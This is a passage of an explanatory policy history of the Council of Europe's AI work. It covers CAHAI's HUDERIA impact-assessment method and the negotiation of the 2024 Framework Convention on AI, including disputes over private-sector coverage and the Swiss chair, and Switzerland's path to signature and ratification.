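The committee proposed a separate, non-binding method for checking how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method, called HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment), came from the Policy Development Group. The group discussed a first version on 27 May and decided to add a checklist of questions to make it more practical.

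At the July plenary, most delegations supported the approach. Some wanted the assessment to cover the benefits of AI as well, but most preferred to concentrate on risks so that the tool would be usable. The committee followed the majority, so HUDERIA does not weigh good effects against bad ones. Whether a legitimate interest can justify a system despite its risks is left to a later stage.

All systems would first go through a short initial review. Only those with clear and objective signs of risk would need the full assessment, which has four steps:

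1. Identify the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
2. Assess how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. Establish who is responsible for dealing with them.
4. Choose measures to reduce the risks and keep evaluating the system.

The operator would repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the system. The committee admitted that effects on democracy and the rule of law are harder to assess than effects on human rights, where the obligations are clearly defined. It suggested using harm to a right as an indication of harm to democracy or the rule of law, since a system that hampers free assembly, for instance, also hampers democracy.

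In November the Legal Frameworks Group clarified that the possible legal instrument should include an impact assessment but need not include the HUDERIA method. A state could thus be required to assess risks and still use its own method.

### An example: a claim for housing benefit

Suppose a city uses AI to help decide who receives housing benefit. The system recommends approval or refusal, and an official makes the final decision.

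The city would carry out the initial review before using the system. A full assessment would probably follow, because the system affects many people, some of them vulnerable, and someone wrongly refused could lose their home. The city should involve people who might be affected, including claimants. It would also have to examine what the system measures. Comparing income and rent with the legal limits is ordinary administration. If the software also rated claimants on their general behaviour, it would come close to the social scoring that the committee singled out, and the state might have to consider a ban.

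Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim and the official agrees. The claimant should learn that the city used AI and receive meaningful information about the AI's role. She could ask for human review and challenge the refusal before an authority or a court. These duties also cover decisions that AI merely informs, so the city could not avoid them by arguing that an official had signed the letter. The proposal is broader here than the feasibility study, where the applicant's right depended on the system having played a substantial part. But the study provided for an explanation of how the system works, while the public-sector chapter of 2021 provides only for information about its role. A separate provision on explainability might fill that gap, depending on how negotiators wrote it.

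The city might also withhold some details by claiming an overriding ground, such as the need to keep its fraud checks secret. The committee called for "adequate" human review without defining the word, so a two-minute check by a second official might be enough. A public register listing the system's purpose, performance and assessment results would help the claimant and her lawyer, but the committee suggested it only for a possible additional instrument. Rules on which data the city may use to judge a claim would also have to come from a sectoral text or national law. If the refusal was wrong and she fell behind with her rent, whether she got compensation would depend on national law.

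## From CAHAI to the CAI and the treaty

The foreign ministers moved towards a treaty in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, half a year before CAHAI adopted its paper on the possible elements. When their Deputies considered the paper in February 2022, CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), already had a mandate to negotiate.

### The ministers' decisions

In the feasibility study, CAHAI asked the Committee of Ministers to instruct it to work out the elements of a legal framework, according to MediaLaws' *Council of Europe's artificial intelligence expert committee CAHAI adopts feasibility study*. The Legal Frameworks Group started work on these elements in February 2021. It is unclear whether the Deputies had formally answered by then, but CAHAI hardly needed an answer because its original mandate already covered the "potential elements".

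In Hamburg, the ministers took note of the feasibility study and gave priority to work on "an appropriate legal framework". They asked their Deputies to look particularly at a framework combining a binding transversal instrument with general principles and binding or non-binding texts for individual sectors. Negotiations on the transversal instrument were to start by the ministers' next session, in May 2022. The ministers later quoted this decision to the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, in the Council of Europe's *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021).

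The ministers had set a date for negotiations, which suggests that they had mostly made up their minds, although the Deputies were still formally to examine "the full range of possible options". CAHAI itself had proposed the combination of texts the year before. Delegations that still doubted the need for a treaty were by then opposing a course that their own foreign ministers had helped to set.

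The CAI's first terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), took effect on 1 January 2022. CAHAI's members knew about the new committee by 2 December, when they decided to pass their unpublished drafts to it. So the ministers set up the CAI before they considered CAHAI's final paper. The possible elements served as advice to the negotiators, but the decision to negotiate did not depend on them. The terms of reference cite the Hamburg decisions but do not mention the paper.

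The wording of the task became firmer in stages:

- **September 2019:** CAHAI was to examine the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework.
- **January 2022:** The CAI was to negotiate a legal framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument and other texts, and to deliver an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023. Neither phrase strictly required a treaty.
- **September 2022:** The CAI discussed a "Zero Draft" of a convention intended to be legally binding, according to ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022).
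- **The CAI's later terms of reference:** The Council of Europe asked for a "Draft Framework Convention" by 30 April 2024, and for a separate, non-binding method of impact assessment by the end of that year.

Russia, a frequent objector in CAHAI, ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe on 16 March 2022, so the CAI had 46 member states when it first met in April.

### A Swiss chair and a separate Swiss delegation

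At that first meeting, the CAI elected Thomas Schneider as its chair. He had served on CAHAI's Bureau for two years and knew the subject and the people involved. Swissinfo's article *AI regulation*, from the last months of the negotiations, describes him as well regarded among governments for his skills and experience.

A chair runs the meetings for all members, so it is awkward for him to argue his own government's case. The CAI's terms of reference therefore provided for the Council of Europe to pay the travel costs of two representatives from the chair's state and one from every other member state. Switzerland still had only one vote. Roger Dubach, a delegate since 2019, led the Swiss delegation, which came from the same three ministries as before.

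The Federal Council approved the delegation's negotiating mandate on 16 September 2022, five days before the plenary at which the negotiations were to begin. IEU Monitoring (2022) republished its press release, which gives these aims:

- International rules should build on existing law.
- They should regulate the negative effects of AI and not the technology itself.
- They should foster innovation while guaranteeing human rights, including data protection.
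- They should leave states "significant freedom", so that countries with the same values can apply them whether or not they belong to the Council of Europe.

The Federal Council also wanted transparent negotiations that included companies, non-governmental organisations and researchers.

Most of this was already in the Swiss papers of 2019. The aim of leaving states freedom is similar to the papers' call for rules that respect differences between national policies. Regulating the technology's effects instead of the technology itself fits Switzerland's mostly technology-neutral law.

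Switzerland's attitude to a binding text had changed. In 2019 the federal project group had taken no side on binding rules. By September 2022 the government was sending a delegation to negotiate what it called in a press release a "binding legal framework", a firmer description than the one in the CAI's own terms of reference. In between, the foreign ministry had produced a report on AI and international rules, and the Federal Council took note of it on 13 April 2022. This is evidently the study that the 2019 working group had requested by the end of 2020. The Federal Council based the delegation's mandate on the report's conclusions and on the government's digital foreign policy strategy for 2021–2024.

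The press release omits the project group's doubts about self-regulation. It also does not explain how far the treaty should cover private companies, which became the main dispute of the negotiations.

### What became of CAHAI's proposals

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The treaty differs from the possible elements most clearly in how it treats private companies.

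| Subject | CAHAI's possible elements, 2021 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The treaty covers public authorities and companies alike. | The treaty applies to authorities and companies acting for them. States must address the risks from other companies, but may use "other appropriate measures" instead of the treaty's rules. |
| National security | National defence is excluded. National security and dual use are left to the negotiators. | National defence is excluded. States need not apply the treaty to activities protecting national security, on the understanding that these respect international law, including human rights. |
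| Bans and moratoria | States may ban or suspend a use if the risk is unacceptable and no other measure works equally well. Some biometrics and social scoring may need particular attention. | Each state must assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. No uses are named. |
| Supervision | Independent national authorities, plus a committee of the parties. | One or more independent and impartial national oversight mechanisms, plus a Conference of the Parties to which states report. |
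| Impact assessment | Assessment is required. The HUDERIA method is separate and non-binding. | States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. HUDERIA remains separate and non-binding. |

The last two rows show little change. The negotiators kept the possibility of bans but dropped the examples that CAHAI had added after a year of argument. Each government now decides what is unacceptable. But the negotiators also dropped CAHAI's test that no other measure would work equally well, so the treaty itself does not make a ban harder to justify.

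The reasons for the change on companies are better known than those for the other changes. Swissinfo reported that the US delegates had proposed leaving binding rules for the private sector out of the treaty. American industry groups were pressing for this, and in January 2024 they wrote to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken that such rules would endanger their country's lead in AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. They argued that conventions of this kind traditionally protect people from the state, not from other private parties.

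That argument is somewhat accurate about human rights treaties, but it is a weak reason for limiting one on AI. Companies develop most AI systems and make many of the decisions that concerned CAHAI, such as those in hiring. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US think tank that followed the negotiations, told Swissinfo that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI. More than 90 organisations and academics, including Karsten Donnay, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, signed an open letter asking the states to cover both the public and private sectors.

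By early 2024 the drafting group had two options for how the treaty would cover private companies. The EU and civil society groups preferred the "opt-out", under which the treaty would bind both the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt companies for a time, with a review after some years. The United States and, according to Swissinfo, the Swiss delegation wanted the "opt-in", under which the treaty would bind only the public sector and governments would merely "seek to ensure" suitable measures for companies.

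The adopted text lies between the two. A state must address the risks that private companies create and declare how it will do so, but it can choose measures much weaker than the treaty's own rules. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, considered the treaty not especially binding because of its opt-in nature. This is a fair criticism of the provision on companies, but it is less convincing for public authorities, which have no such choice outside national security.

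Reiners also criticised the exemption for national security, citing Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. CAHAI's version would probably have excluded military targeting too, as a matter of national defence. The exemption matters more for surveillance and the work of security services. The negotiators' reasons for agreeing to such a broad exemption are not documented.

In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*, some civil society organisations that had taken part in CAHAI wrote that its recommendations fell short of full respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They were therefore unlikely to welcome a treaty that required less of companies than CAHAI had proposed.

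Another complaint was that the draft left out AI's effects on the environment. The final preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026, in German) encourages states to consider wider risks to health, the environment and employment, but a preamble creates no obligations of its own.

### The criticism of the chair

Critics held Schneider partly responsible for the weaker text. The most serious accusation came from unnamed sources quoted by the news site Euractiv, and Swissinfo repeated it. The sources said that Schneider and the Council of Europe's secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations" but promoted the arguments of the United States and other observer states and put opposing arguments aside.

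Schneider called this unfair and said all sides accused him of giving their position too little attention. He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion. He said that when in doubt, he preferred to include another proposed amendment in the document, even if he was sure it would never win a majority.

This is a reasonable way to chair a negotiation, but it might also explain some of the complaints. The observer states had no vote, so a chair who keeps proposals under discussion whether or not they could win a majority helps those states more than he helps the members who could outvote them. This could happen without anyone being biased. The accusation is difficult to test because the sources were anonymous, Swissinfo gives no specific incident, and the drafting group met in private.

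Observers had helped to draft CAHAI's feasibility study, but in the CAI only governments took part in the drafting group. Outside organisations could comment and propose amendments in special plenary meetings. Some participants told Swissinfo that this made it impossible for them to correct compromises the governments had already reached. Rotenberg called the exclusion a "red flag". Schneider replied that delegates need to feel comfortable if they are to find a compromise and convince their governments of it. He may well be right about how diplomats behave, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Swiss government's call for transparent and inclusive negotiations.

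He also defended the effort to win over countries outside Europe. He argued that other countries would not be inclined to sign if the committee considered only what was good for Europe, and said that a global approach was part of his mandate. Swissinfo objected that the terms of reference asked only for "a global view of the subject" and consultation with international partners, not for as many signatures as possible. Swissinfo read that passage correctly, but neither of Schneider's aims was his own invention. CAHAI had also wanted states outside Europe to be able to join, and the phrase "conducive to innovation", on which he relied, comes from the ministers' decision in Hamburg. Neither CAHAI nor the ministers had settled how much protection to give up for more signatures.

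Euractiv also suggested a national motive, since a diplomatic success might help Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister, become the Council of Europe's secretary general. Berset declined to comment. Schneider did not believe the rumour and said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. Berset did get the post later in 2024, but that does not show that this motive influenced the negotiations.

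Schneider's conduct as chair is a separate question from the Swiss position. The delegation under Dubach was entitled to favour the opt-in, and its preference does not show that Schneider steered the committee towards it. The charge against him, even if true, would not make the US position Swiss policy. But Schneider remained deputy director of OFCOM, which had its own representatives in the delegation. The Swiss delegation also took the same side on private companies as the United States, which Schneider was accused of favouring. This helps explain why critics connected his conduct with the Swiss position.

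### Switzerland and the treaty since 2024

Switzerland did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature in September 2024. The Federal Council had asked the administration for an overview of ways to regulate AI and was waiting for the result. The overview drew on an analysis of the treaty and the EU's AI Act, a survey of Swiss law by sector, and a comparison of 20 countries.

The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) reports that the government decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the treaty. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, signed it in Strasbourg on 27 March, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Switzerland is not bound by the treaty's obligations until it ratifies, and the government first wants to settle the necessary changes to Swiss law.

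The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the bill with OFCOM and the foreign ministry, so the three ministries that went to Strasbourg in 2019 are now working on the treaty in Switzerland. In October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice held a workshop on the subject, and its papers for the workshop are in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. General rules will be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, and other changes will be made sector by sector where possible.

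As of 28 October 2026, the ministries were still working on the bill, and the public consultation was planned for spring 2027. OFCOM had announced a consultation draft for the end of 2026, so the work seems to be a few months late. Ratification before 2028 looks unlikely, because after the consultation the government has to revise the bill and submit it to parliament, and voters may be able to demand a referendum.

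The government also plans non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. On the same day in October, OFCOM published a guide to help companies and associations write their own codes of conduct, with model text at three levels of detail. The government is using self-regulation to supplement legislation, which fits the doubts of 2019 better than relying on self-regulation alone. How much the law will require of private companies is still open. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, from Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), describes the treaty as covering primarily state actors. Switzerland must declare by the time it ratifies which of the two routes it will take for private actors.

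Rösti has continued to favour light international rules. In July 2026 he said that international governance of AI was positive if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. A Swiss ratification would count towards both. Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe. At about that time, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests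 that too few others had ratified.
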